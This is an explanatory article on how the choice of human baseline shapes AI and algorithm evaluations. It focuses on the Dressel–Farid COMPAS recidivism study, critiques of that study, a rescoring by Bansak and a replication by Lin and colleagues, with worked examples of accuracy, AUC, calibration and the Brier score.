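# How the Choice of Human Baseline Changes Conclusions Drawn from AI Evaluations

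## What a human baseline is and what is measured against it

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people, under stated conditions, that researchers compare with an AI system's performance. Any claim that a system is below, at or above "human level" depends on a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Research on predicting reoffending is an unusually clear example. Dressel and Farid (2018) reported that people without training in criminal justice predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) found a similar result under similar conditions, but people did much worse than algorithms on other sets of cases. The gap was largest when participants were not told whether their answers were right.

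Which result is right matters to lawyers because US courts admit expert testimony only if it helps the judge or jury. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* reports that several commentators have cited Dressel and Farid to argue that risk instruments are no more accurate than lay factfinders. If the commentators are right, an expert who reports a risk score adds little to what jurors could work out themselves.

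Setting a human baseline means deciding which people to test, what to tell them about each case, whether they practise and get feedback, how much time and which tools they have, which cases they see, how to score their answers, and which figure represents the whole group, such as the mean, the best person's score, or a majority vote. Changing any of these choices can change the human score even when the AI system stays the same, so "human level" has no definite meaning until the choices are stated.

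*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind proposal for tracking progress toward artificial general intelligence. Its baseline is a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who do the same tasks as the system with the same instructions, answer format and access to tools. The system's score is the percentage of the sample it outperforms. The paper argues that a system above the median in all ten of the cognitive faculties it covers would probably do well in many real settings, and that one at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. If the sample were made up of surgeons or tax lawyers instead, the same answers could earn the system a different score.

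Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, object that the average human score used as a baseline often comes from people who were easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers. They propose grading each test item by the share *p* of the world's population who could answer it correctly, on the scale L = −log_B(*p*). With B = 10, an item that one person in a hundred gets right is at level 2. Because nobody has tested the world's population, they use a language model to extrapolate from the groups that have taken the tests, so the human reference is partly a model's estimate. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises claims that AI has reached general human ability because they leave "human" unspecified and their apparent success depends on a favourable choice of comparison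 group.

Reports often give too little detail for a reader to tell how the people were tested. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks (standard test sets) for models that handle images and text. Of these, 49 include a human baseline and 47 give its score. One states a time limit for the people, and one gives the screen resolution.

### Four claims that a baseline can support

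The right baseline depends on its purpose. Someone may want to show that a system matches people, could replace them, helps them, or has become dangerous.

To show that a system matches people, a researcher needs to give both the same cases and information and score them the same way. The baseline can consist of lay people as long as the claim is about lay people.

Replacement is harder to establish, because the system has to be compared with the people who do the job now, working as they normally do. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk assessment in courts, writes a tool's prediction as f(X), where X is recorded facts such as age and criminal history, and a judge's prediction as g(X, U, ε). U is whatever the judge sees that the data lack, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε is noise, such as fatigue or a demeanour that means nothing. An experiment that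 gives both the judge and the tool only X tests how well people process recorded facts. It removes U, which might help a judge, and much of ε, which would not, so it doesn't show what would happen if the tool took over. Burnell and colleagues similarly say in their proposal that cognitive tests are no substitute for testing a system on the actual work it will do.

To test whether a system helps people, researchers compare people who have it with similar people who do not. They call this experiment an uplift trial when the system is an AI model. A tool can outperform judges on its own and still not improve their decisions, since judges may ignore it or follow it in the wrong cases. In the studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed, giving judges a risk score changed their bail and sentencing decisions only slightly, if at all.

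Danger thresholds also use human baselines. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, bars deployment of a model with "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the definitions of "High". In biology and chemistry, the model must give novices meaningful help toward creating a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. In AI self-improvement, its impact must equal that of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineering assistant, compared with the researchers' 2024 baseline. A model could fall short of every expert virologist and still meet the biology and chemistry threshold, because the comparison is with what a novice could do without it. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated all three GPT-5.6 models High for biological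 and chemical risk and for cybersecurity, and none High for self-improvement.

### Recidivism and the scores that predict it

Recidivism means reoffending, but no dataset records every offence. Researchers count rearrests, or returns to prison, within a set period, so a person who reoffends and escapes arrest counts as not having reoffended. The definition also changes how common the outcome is. In the Florida data that Lin and colleagues used, 48% of defendants were rearrested for some crime within two years and 11% for a violent one.

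COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) belongs to the company equivant, formerly Northpointe. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* (Räz, 2022) reports that defendants answer 137 questions after arrest, including whether their parents ever went to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. One model scores the risk of any reoffending within two years and another the risk of violent reoffending. Scores run from 1 to 10, with 1–4 labelled low, 5–7 medium and 8–10 high.

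It is disputed how many of the 137 answers affect the risk score. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to Dressel and Farid, equivant says that the score has only six inputs and that the great majority of the items measure an offender's needs. Outsiders cannot check this directly because the formula is private. The number matters for the comparison with people because a tool that uses six inputs has far less of an information advantage over someone reading a short case description than one that uses 137.

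COMPAS's developers started from the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), which courts and probation services in many countries use. An assessor rates the offender on ten factors, including criminal history, employment, antisocial companions and substance use, and the ratings add up to a score. Psychologists chose the factors based on theory and earlier research. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that most risk instruments now in use rely on classical statistics of this sort and few use machine learning, so "algorithm" in this dispute usually means something close to a weighted checklist.

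### Why researchers expected the algorithms to win

In 1928 the sociologist Burgess published a study of 3,000 Illinois parolees that compared a simple count with the forecasts of three prison psychiatrists. For each parolee, Burgess counted how many of 21 factors looked favourable. The psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure. They also left a sizable share of cases undecided, whereas the count covered everyone. Grove and Meehl (1996) describe the study in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and know of no earlier comparison of the two methods.

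The second author, the psychologist Paul Meehl, had made the question famous with his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviewed about 20 studies comparing clinicians' judgement with a formula. The formula did at least as well in all but one study, and that one later turned out to rest on inflated statistics and should have counted as a tie.

By 1996 Grove and Meehl had 136 studies to compare, on subjects including medical diagnosis, job performance, bankruptcy and parole violation. The formula was more accurate in 64, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the other 64 were about equal. A difference counted only if it was at least roughly as large as that between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. Most of the studies favoured the clinicians by giving them all the information the formula used, plus more. Training and experience made almost no difference. Grove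 and Meehl thought it fair to credit ties to the formula as well, since a formula is generally cheaper. That is reasonable for choosing a method, but a tie does not show that the formula is more accurate.

How far this applies to courts was less certain than many assumed. The legal scholar Starr objected in 2014 that the vast majority of the studies came from other fields and that the average advantage was modest. In *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021) found that none of the nine systematic reviews on offending had directly compared tools with unaided judgement. Of the 46 underlying studies of unaided judgement, 89% had a high risk of bias. Many had never asked anyone for a prediction. They instead treated a decision, such as whether to release a prisoner, as a forecast, though a board may keep someone in prison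 for reasons unrelated to risk.

Better evidence has since supported the old conclusion. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, pooled 31 studies that directly compared the two, covering 45,673 judgements of risk. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better, even after adjustment for risk of bias. But the people in these studies mostly had to decide for themselves which facts mattered. When participants read a short description of each defendant, much of that selection has been done for them, so these studies give less reason to expect them to do worse than the tools.

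### The measures, on ten invented defendants

The conclusion can depend on the scoring method, even when the people and the cases stay the same. Suppose a tool and a lay person each estimate, for each of ten defendants, the probability of rearrest within two years. The person ranks the defendants in the same order as the tool but gives each one a probability 25 percentage points higher.

| Defendant | Rearrested? | Tool | Person |
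|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 70% | 95% |
| B | no | 60% | 85% |
| C | yes | 45% | 70% |
| D | no | 35% | 60% |
| E | no | 30% | 55% |
| F | yes | 20% | 45% |
| G | no | 15% | 40% |
| H | no | 10% | 35% |
| I | no | 10% | 35% |
| J | no | 5% | 30% |

The *base rate*, the share of cases in which the outcome occurs, is 3 in 10. *Accuracy* is the share of yes/no answers that are right, so measuring it requires a cut-off that turns probabilities into answers. With a cut-off of 50%, the tool answers yes for A and B. It is wrong about B and misses C and F, so its accuracy is 70%. The person answers yes for A to E and gets 60%. A *trivial rule*, which always gives the most common answer, here "no", also gets 70%. The tool therefore beats the person but only ties with a rule that ignores the defendants. The trivial rule becomes more accurate as the outcome gets rarer. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point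 out, if fewer than 5% reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time.

The *hit rate* is the share of actual positives that get a yes, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of actual negatives that do. The tool catches one of the three people who were rearrested (33%) and wrongly flags one of the seven who were not (14%). The person's rates are 67% and 43%, and the trivial rule's are both zero. Which is best depends on how bad it is to miss a reoffender compared with flagging someone harmless. If the tool's cut-off is lowered to 25%, it gives exactly the same answers as the person and so has the same 60% accuracy. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi regard the choice of cut-off as a value judgement, which data alone cannot settle.

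*AUC*, the area under the curve, does not depend on the cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. Three positives and seven negatives make 21 pairs. A outranks all seven negatives, C outranks six and F four, so the AUC is 17/21, or 0.81. The person's AUC is the same, because adding 25 points to every score does not change the order. The trivial rule ranks nobody above anybody, so its AUC is 0.5 with ties counted as half. Six real pretrial tools did worse than this invented one, with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 in a systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite.

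AUC does not measure *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The tool's probabilities average 30%, which is the base rate, while the person's average 55%. Calibration should also hold within bands of risk. For the five riskiest defendants, the tool's average is 48% and the person's is 73%, but only two of the five (40%) were rearrested. Ten cases are far too few to test this properly.

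The *Brier score* reflects both ranking and calibration. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *Y*, which is 1 for a rearrest and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. For defendant A, the tool's squared error is (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09. Over all ten defendants, the tool scores 0.165 and the person about 0.228. Someone who knew only the base rate and said 30% every time would score 0.21, which is better than the person's score even though the person ranked the defendants well.

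The score also gives participants a reason to report the probability they believe. A participant who believes the chance of rearrest is *q* and reports *p* expects a squared error of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q. Lin and colleagues therefore used the score to set their participants' bonuses, though they wrote it as 1 − (Y − p)² so that higher is better. The tool would average 0.835 on their version.

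## The experiment in which lay people matched a court algorithm

The experiment began as an undergraduate thesis by Julia Dressel, a computer science student at Dartmouth College. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica had reported that COMPAS predicted too much reoffending among black defendants and too little among white ones. Dressel noticed that people arguing about this bias assumed the algorithm was at least more accurate than a person. Her thesis, *Accuracy and Racial Biases of Recidivism Prediction Instruments* (Dressel, 2017), pointed out that no contemporary comparison existed, and she set out to make one with Hany Farid, a Dartmouth computer scientist. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) concluded that COMPAS is no more accurate or fair than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and that a formula using only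 two facts about a defendant does nearly as well as COMPAS.

Dressel and Farid randomly drew 1,000 defendants from a set of 7,214 in Broward County, Florida, and used the same 1,000 throughout. The set included COMPAS scores from 2013 and 2014 and arrest records for the following two years. Slightly under half of the defendants were rearrested, so predicting that no one would be rearrested would have been right about 52% of the time.

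The researchers described each defendant in a few sentences containing seven facts: age, sex, the current charge, whether it was a felony or a misdemeanour, and the numbers of adult convictions, juvenile felonies and juvenile misdemeanours. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read 50 descriptions and predicted, yes or no, whether the person would commit another crime within two years. After every answer, participants learned whether they were right and saw their accuracy so far. They earned $1 for the task and a $5 bonus if they got more than 65% right.

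Twenty people judged each of the 1,000 defendants, so the 400 participants gave 20,000 answers in total. A different group did the same task with the defendant's race added to the description. COMPAS was correct for 65.2% of the same defendants, counting a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend.

### One experiment, several human scores

The average participant was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS. Twenty people judged each block of 50 defendants, so a hard block would lower all 20 scores. To test whether the gap could be due to chance, Dressel and Farid therefore compared the median score in each of the 20 blocks with COMPAS's accuracy on the same block. The medians averaged 62.8%, which is significantly lower than COMPAS's 65.2%, but only just (P = 0.045). If there were no real difference, a gap this large would turn up in fewer than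 one experiment in 20.

Dressel and Farid also took a majority vote of the 20 people who judged each defendant. The majority was right 67.0% of the time, which was not significantly different from COMPAS's accuracy.

| Human score | Accuracy | Compared with COMPAS (65.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all participants | 62.1% | 3.1 points lower |
| Average of the 20 block medians | 62.8% | 2.4 points lower, P = 0.045 |
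| Majority vote of 20 people | 67.0% | 1.8 points higher, not significant |

The claim that lay people match COMPAS rests on combining their predictions by vote. COMPAS was more accurate than a single untrained person. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues made this complaint in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, whose subtitle describes the same experiment as showing that the algorithm is more accurate than humans and as good as a group of 20.

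News reports confused the individual workers' scores with the score from their vote. Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?* compared the individual score of 63% with COMPAS's 65% and reported no significant difference, but that finding applies only to the vote. A Verge story reproduced in the AI Incident Database gave 67% as the median worker's accuracy.

The crowd and COMPAS may still differ in accuracy, even though the difference in the study was not statistically significant. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), the college's announcement of the study, reports that the two agreed on 69.2% of defendants. At that rate of agreement, the crowd's 1.8-point lead has a margin of error of roughly 3.4 points, so the crowd could be about five points better than COMPAS or nearly two points worse. This is fairly good evidence that COMPAS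 has no large advantage over a vote of 20 people on cases like these, but it does not change the result for single participants.

### Why twenty people were hardly better than one

Voting helps when people make different mistakes. Take three judges who are each right 62% of the time and whose errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right, which has a probability of 0.62³ = 0.238, or if exactly two are, which has a probability of 3 × 0.62² × 0.38 = 0.438. Together that makes 67.7%. For 20 such judges, with a coin toss to settle ties, the probability is

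Σ (k = 11 to 20) C(20, k) × 0.62^k × 0.38^(20−k) + ½ × C(20, 10) × 0.62^10 × 0.38^10,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* judges are right. The sum is about 0.81 and the term for ties about 0.05, so the vote would be right 86% of the time.

The real vote was right 67.0% of the time. Twenty participants together did slightly worse than three independent judges would have done.

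They fell so far short because they mostly made the same mistakes. Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, reanalysed the answers and found that on average 80% of the people who judged the same defendant agreed, or 16 out of 20. If 20 people with 62% accuracy had judged independently, the larger side would have averaged only about 13. All the participants had read the same seven facts about each defendant. If a young man with six convictions stays out of trouble, nearly everyone will have predicted wrongly, and a majority vote doesn't correct the error. Recruiting a much larger crowd wouldn't help either, because as a crowd grows, the accuracy of its majority vote approaches the share of defendants whom most people judge correctly.

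COMPAS and the crowd also made many of the same mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that both were right for 49.0% of defendants and both were wrong for 18.9%. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong for only about 12%. COMPAS alone was right for 16.2%, and the crowd alone for 15.9%.

These shares give the crowd an accuracy of 64.9% rather than 67.0%, which puts it just below COMPAS. The treatment of ties may explain the difference, since Tan and colleagues' cut-off counts a ten–ten split as a yes. If so, a choice few readers would notice reverses whether the crowd or COMPAS ranks higher, although the gap is too small to be statistically significant in either case.

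### Two facts were enough

The defendants whom both COMPAS and the crowd judged correctly were easy cases. Tan and colleagues found that the defendants whom both rightly expected to reoffend had 7.9 prior offences on average and were about 30 years old, while those whom both rightly expected not to reoffend had 0.34 and were about 40. The defendants both got wrong looked much like everyone else in age and record. In models built to reproduce each set of predictions, the number of prior offences mattered most for both COMPAS and the crowd, followed by age. The crowd put somewhat more weight than COMPAS on prior offences and on whether the charge was a felony.

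Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that Dressel and Farid's own standard statistical model, using the seven facts, was right 66.6% of the time, against 65.4% for COMPAS on the full set of defendants. When they cut the inputs to age and the number of previous convictions, accuracy stayed at about 67%, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018).

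This makes the participants' success less surprising. If age and criminal record carry nearly all the predictive information in the data, anyone who sees both and knows that young people with long records are more likely to be arrested again can predict almost as well as the data allow. Farid told Pacific Standard that accuracy normally rises with more data, and that the lack of improvement here suggests, without proving, that there may be no more predictive information to find. The other possibility is that nobody has recorded the facts that would help. Tan and colleagues tried combining the crowd's predictions with COMPAS's and got only small gains, which fits either explanation.

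Equivant, which makes COMPAS, disputed the figure of 137 inputs and objected that the study had no external validation sample, meaning a set of defendants from outside the data. The objection about inputs does little to weaken the study's finding. In an email quoted in a news story that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Dressel and Farid replied that two facts and an online survey match COMPAS however many inputs it has. The objection about validation has more force against the two-fact formula, because Dressel and Farid fitted its weights to Broward County defendants, and a formula fitted in one place can do worse in another. It has little force against the participants, who started with no model of Broward County, though they did learn something from the feedback.

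### Errors by race

Dressel and Farid also claimed that COMPAS was no fairer than lay people. Pacific Standard reports that COMPAS and the participants both had false-alarm rates close to 40% for black defendants and below 30% for white defendants. Both were also more likely to miss white defendants who went on to be arrested than black defendants who did.

The participants who produced this pattern did not know anyone's race. They did know each defendant's criminal record, which is correlated with race, a point Chicago Policy Review makes about the data COMPAS uses. When Dressel and Farid showed race to the second group, the vote was 66.5% accurate instead of 67.0%, and the disparity remained. Tan and colleagues found that this group rated black defendants slightly higher and white defendants slightly lower, by about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. The two groups were different people,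 so such a small shift might not reappear if the same people did both versions.

False alarm rates can differ between two groups even when the people flagged in each are equally likely to be rearrested. Suppose that in each group a tool flags 60% of those who will be rearrested, and that 60% of the people it flags are rearrested. If 50 of the 100 people in one group are rearrested, the tool flags 30 of them and wrongly flags 20 others, or 40% of the 50 who are not rearrested. If 40 of the 100 people in the other group are rearrested, it flags 24 of them and wrongly flags 16 others, or only 27% of the 60 who are not rearrested. Holsinger and colleagues object that Dressel and Farid relied on such error rates without resolving the problem of different base rates.

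The objection makes these rates weaker evidence of bias, but it applies equally to COMPAS and to the participants, so the comparison between them stands. It also doesn't settle whether the base rates themselves are fair. Dressel and Farid noted that black people are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences, so a rearrest may partly reflect whom the police choose to arrest.

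### The same answers with a different score

Bansak (2019), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reused the answers Dressel and Farid had collected but scored them differently. Judges and policymakers using a risk score often want a probability, because different decisions call for different cut-offs. Releasing someone under supervision may be reasonable at a risk that would rule out unconditional release. Bansak therefore treated the share of yes votes as the crowd's probability estimate, so 14 yes votes out of 20 became 70%.

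For comparison, Bansak trained two models on defendants outside the test set, using the same seven facts: a logistic regression, which gives each fact a fixed weight, and boosted trees, which add together many small decision trees. Bansak repeated the exercise 1,000 times, each time with a new random test set of 1,000 defendants, to see how much chance affected the results. The ranges below contain the middle 95% of results. Yes/no answers use a cut-off of 50%, and the miss rate is the share of actual reoffenders who got a no.

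| Measure | Vote of 20 | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.670 | 0.650–0.703 | 0.657–0.710 |
| AUC | 0.709 | 0.694–0.751 | 0.705–0.764 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.323 | 0.181–0.255 | 0.209–0.285 |
| Miss rate | 0.338 | 0.403–0.499 | 0.356–0.445 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.240 | 0.203–0.222 | 0.196–0.217 |

The crowd looks comparable to the models on accuracy and AUC. Bansak also ran the comparison with the test set fixed to the 1,000 defendants whom participants had judged, varying only the training data. The crowd's accuracy then fell just below both models' ranges, which start at 0.672, and its AUC fell further below ranges that run from 0.730 to 0.748. This version has the advantage of comparing everyone on the same defendants, but its ranges don't account for chance in which 1,000 defendants Dressel and Farid drew. Bansak calls the evidence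 on these two measures limited and perhaps inconclusive.

The false-alarm and miss rates differ mainly because the models flagged fewer people. Bansak found that moving the cut-off to balance the two rates reduces accuracy only slightly.

The Brier score clearly separates the crowd from the models. Someone who gave every defendant a 48% probability of rearrest, the overall rate, would score 0.48 × 0.52, or just under 0.25. The crowd's score of 0.240 is about 4% better than this, and the models' scores range from 11% to 21% better.

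The crowd ranks defendants fairly well, but treating its vote shares as probabilities worsens its score. A vote share measures how many people put the risk above one half, and people who have read the same facts tend to agree about that. Suppose all 20 participants think a defendant has a 65% chance of being rearrested. Each has to answer yes or no, so all 20 answer yes, and the vote share is 100%. If 65% is the true chance, the expected squared error is 0.35, compared with 0.23 for a prediction of 65%.

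The data show this overconfidence. Bansak found many vote shares near 0% and 100%, where the models made few predictions. When the predictions were sorted into ten bands and each band's average was compared with the share of defendants who were rearrested, the crowd was consistently further off than the models. A higher vote share sometimes went with a lower rearrest rate, though with 1,000 defendants some of that could be noise. The crowd's calibration looked even worse in the group that saw the defendants' race.

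Bansak concedes that Dressel and Farid never called the vote shares probabilities, and that nobody should necessarily expect votes to be well calibrated. The Brier score therefore doesn't refute their finding about yes/no accuracy. Nor does it directly evaluate COMPAS, which Bansak's comparison does not include. The comparison instead challenges Dressel and Farid's claim that their results "cast significant doubt on the entire effort of algorithmic recidivism prediction", because a statistical model using the same seven facts produced probabilities that a court could use, and the crowd's votes did not. We can't tell from yes/no answers how well the participants would have done if asked for probabilities.

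### Did the experiment make the task too easy?

Holsinger and colleagues argue that the experiment's conditions gave participants an advantage that real decision-makers lack. Several of them had spent much of their careers developing and studying risk assessment, though none had ties to COMPAS or its maker. They also fault Dressel and Farid for ignoring the earlier research that compared formulas with unaided judgement. Tan and colleagues note, however, that a well-known review from 2000 included three recidivism studies that measured accuracy, and that people and formulas did about equally well in all three.

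Their strongest objection is that the participants were given seven facts, virtually all of which are well-established predictors of reoffending. A judge or probation officer has to find those facts in a file that may also cover employment, family, mental health, military service and a statement from the victim. Choosing the relevant facts in advance turns unaided judgement into structured judgement, which earlier research had found to be more accurate. Sharad Goel, who later co-authored the replication by Lin and colleagues, gave Route Fifty a similar explanation of why the participants did well. Testing this explanation requires a new experiment in which some people get more information than others, because every participant in the original saw the same seven facts and the only fact that Dressel and Farid ever added was race.

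Holsinger and colleagues also object to the feedback. Judges rarely learn what happened to the people they released, while participants learned the outcome after every answer. They argue that this gave participants the equivalent of years of experience, and that a proper test would have followed it with new cases without feedback. They go too far in comparing the procedure to overfitting, which happens when a model learns the peculiarities of its training cases and then does worse on new ones. Participants answered each case before they learned its outcome, so every answer was a prediction about someone new. The models had feedback too, since they were trained on thousands of defendants together with their outcomes.

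Feedback could still have raised the participants' scores. If the researchers recorded the order of the answers, they could check whether accuracy rose between the first cases and the last. Testing a group without feedback would be more direct. When Lin and colleagues did this with the same defendants, accuracy was 62%, compared with 64% with feedback. Dressel and Farid replied, as Scientific American reported in 2020, that real decision-makers have more experience than online workers. That is true, but judges may learn very little from experience if they don't know the outcomes.

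It is also unclear whether the participants were lay people. The task appeared online under the title "Predicting Crime", with "criminal justice" among its keywords, and Holsinger and colleagues suspect that this attracted people with relevant training or a special interest. They say Dressel and Farid assumed that participants lacked expertise and never asked about it, so the data cannot rule this out. However, the participants' scores do not suggest that most of them were specialists. Individual accuracy ranged from 38% to 80% in Bansak's analysis. Each person judged only 50 cases, so even if everyone's true accuracy were 62%, about two people in 400 would reach 80% by luck. Training might not have mattered much anyway, since it made little difference in the studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed.

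The complaint about pay is the weakest. Holsinger and colleagues suggest that a $5 bonus, on top of $1 for reading 50 cases, might have led some participants to search the internet for predictors of crime. No group worked without the bonus, so its effect is unknown. But a study of what people can do needs participants who try, and there is no reason to think a judge deciding whether to jail someone cares less about the answer than a worker who could earn $5. The median participant scored 64%, so at least half of them did not earn the bonus.

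### What a court tool ought to beat

Dressel and Farid's argument does not depend on online workers resembling judges. Dressel told Pacific Standard that COMPAS should at least outperform people with no training or experience in criminal justice. Farid asked readers to imagine a judge being told that a prediction came from "big data", and then being told that it came from ten people online. If the two sources are equally accurate, the judge should give them similar weight. Farid wanted courts to know how much weight the predictions deserve, but he was not calling for them to abandon the tools.

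This is a reasonable minimum standard, and it holds up against some of the objections. If Holsinger and colleagues are right that participants did well because they had a short list of relevant facts, a court could give its judges the same list at almost no cost, and the case for using COMPAS would depend on what it added. In their rejoinder, they accept that structured judgement has done about as well as formulas in earlier research. They also note that Dressel and Farid wondered whether telling people how much weight to give each fact would improve their predictions further. Anyone who followed such weights exactly would be applying a formula by hand.

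The argument is weaker when applied to courtrooms, because a defendant usually faces one judge. On the original data, one untrained person was less accurate than COMPAS, though only by two or three points. The 2.4-point gap between COMPAS and the block medians means that COMPAS judged 24 more people correctly per 1,000 defendants. Farid's example of ten people online depends on a vote, which no judge has available.

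Survey predictions also do not show directly what judges would do. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) points out that online participants lack expertise and only predict, whereas experts make decisions. It suggests that the participants' accuracy can still arguably serve as a benchmark for experts, but that works only if the experts work under similar conditions, and judges do not.

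## Feedback, base rates and extra information: the replication that reversed the result

Lin and colleagues repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment to measure how much those conditions matter. They varied three features that might have helped the participants and that are all missing in many courtrooms: the short list of predictive facts, the feedback after every answer, and a base rate close to one half. The base rate could help because anyone who answered yes about half the time had the overall frequency right.

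### Four sets of cases, twelve groups of participants

The 645 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, as before. Each judged 50 people, which gave 32,250 answers. The cases came from four datasets.

| Dataset | Cases | Outcome to predict | Base rate | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, Florida | 1,000 | Any rearrest | 48% | Short |
| COMPAS, Florida | 1,000 | Rearrest for a violent crime | 11% | Short |
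| LSI-R, a midwestern state | 311 | Any rearrest | 29% | Short or long |
| LSI-R, a southwestern state | 1,954 | Return to prison | 9% | Short or long |

The two COMPAS rows cover the same 1,000 Broward County defendants that Dressel and Farid had drawn, and differ only in the question asked. The midwestern data cover people under correctional supervision, and the southwestern data cover people on probation.

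Each participant worked on only one dataset. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not and, in the two LSI-R experiments, also randomly and independently assigned them to read short or long descriptions. This produced 12 groups of 48 to 60 people. The effect of feedback is easy to interpret because, with random assignment, the groups with and without it should otherwise be alike. Differences between datasets are harder to interpret because the LSI-R sets differ from the COMPAS sets, and from each other, in place and population as well as base rate. The two COMPAS sets come closest to isolating the effect of the base rate, though violence may also be harder to predict than crime in general.

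Lin and colleagues asked participants for a probability on a 30-point scale, whereas Dressel and Farid had asked for a yes or no. Participants first chose one of six ranges, such as 1 to 16%, and then one of five values within it (2, 5, 8, 12 or 15% for that range). The scale had no 50% option, so the researchers could convert every answer into a yes or a no. They rounded the algorithms' predictions to the same 30 values. They also repeatedly told all participants how common the outcome was in the cases they were judging.

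For the groups with feedback, the researchers counted only the last ten of each person's 50 answers, to measure how well people did after learning from the earlier cases. This favours the participants, and it makes the new scores not quite comparable with Dressel and Farid's 62%, which averages all 50 answers.

### The original result held, and the next one did not

On the original question, people with feedback were right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. A logistic regression that the researchers fitted to the other 6,214 Broward County defendants, using the same facts the participants saw, reached 68%. When the question changed to violent rearrest, both algorithms were right 89% of the time and people were less accurate than either.

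| Outcome | Feedback? | People | COMPAS | Researchers' model | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rearrest | Yes | 64% | 65% | 68% | 52% |
| Any rearrest | No | 62% | 65% | 68% | 52% |
| Violent rearrest | Yes | 83% | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Violent rearrest | No | 60% | 89% | 89% | 89% |

On the original question, people without feedback scored two points lower than people with it. On the rarer outcome, people were six points behind COMPAS with feedback and 29 points behind without it. The large gap therefore appeared only when people predicted the rarer outcome and received no feedback.

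The 2018 participants judged cases with a base rate of 48%, and on those cases people without feedback came within three points of COMPAS. This complicates a common reading of the replication. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, for example, calls the good performance of lay people in 2018 a likely artefact of study design, because immediate feedback made the setting unrealistic. Even the two-point benefit of feedback is uncertain. The group with feedback had 48 members, so its 64% is based on 480 answers and has a margin of error of at least four points. But the effect of feedback on predictions of violent rearrest, 83% against 60%, is far too large to be chance.

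All the human scores in the table are averages over individuals, so the replication does not test the combined vote of 20 people behind the original claim. For individuals, the new results agree with the old ones. In Lin and colleagues' supplementary results, the algorithms' lead without feedback was statistically significant on every dataset, including the original one.

On the two LSI-R datasets, people again did worse than both the existing tool and the researchers' own model, and the gap was again wider without feedback. None of the 645 participants beat the existing tool by a statistically significant margin, but this is weak evidence that none of them were better than the tool. Each participant gave only 50 answers, so even a talented individual had little chance of reaching significance. A person would need a lead of well over ten percentage points over a tool that is right 65% of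 the time.

### Why a rare outcome leaves the same judge behind

Accuracy depends on the base rate as well as on the judge. If *b* is the base rate, *t* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

accuracy = b·t + (1 − b)(1 − f).

The first term is the share of all cases in which the judge correctly predicts reoffending, and the second is the share in which the judge correctly predicts no reoffending. For example, a hypothetical judge with a hit rate of 65% and a false-alarm rate of 40% would have an accuracy of 0.48 × 0.65 + 0.52 × 0.60 = 0.624 at a base rate of 48%, and 0.11 × 0.65 + 0.89 × 0.60 = 0.606 at a base rate of 11%.

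The judge's accuracy falls by less than two points. Over the same range, the accuracy of always answering "no" rises from 52% to 89%, because it equals 1 − b. The table gives the results at all four base rates in the study.

| Base rate | Invented judge | Always "no" | Ratio t/f needed to beat "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 62.4% | 52% | 1.1 |
| 29% | 61.5% | 71% | 2.4 |
| 11% | 60.6% | 89% | 8.1 |
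| 9% | 60.5% | 91% | 10.1 |

The last column follows from the formula. A judge beats the trivial rule only if b·t is greater than (1 − b)·f, meaning that the judge's correct yeses outnumber the false ones. Equivalently, the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate must exceed (1 − b)/b. The invented judge's ratio is 0.65/0.40, or about 1.6, so this judge beats the rule only where more than 38% of people reoffend.

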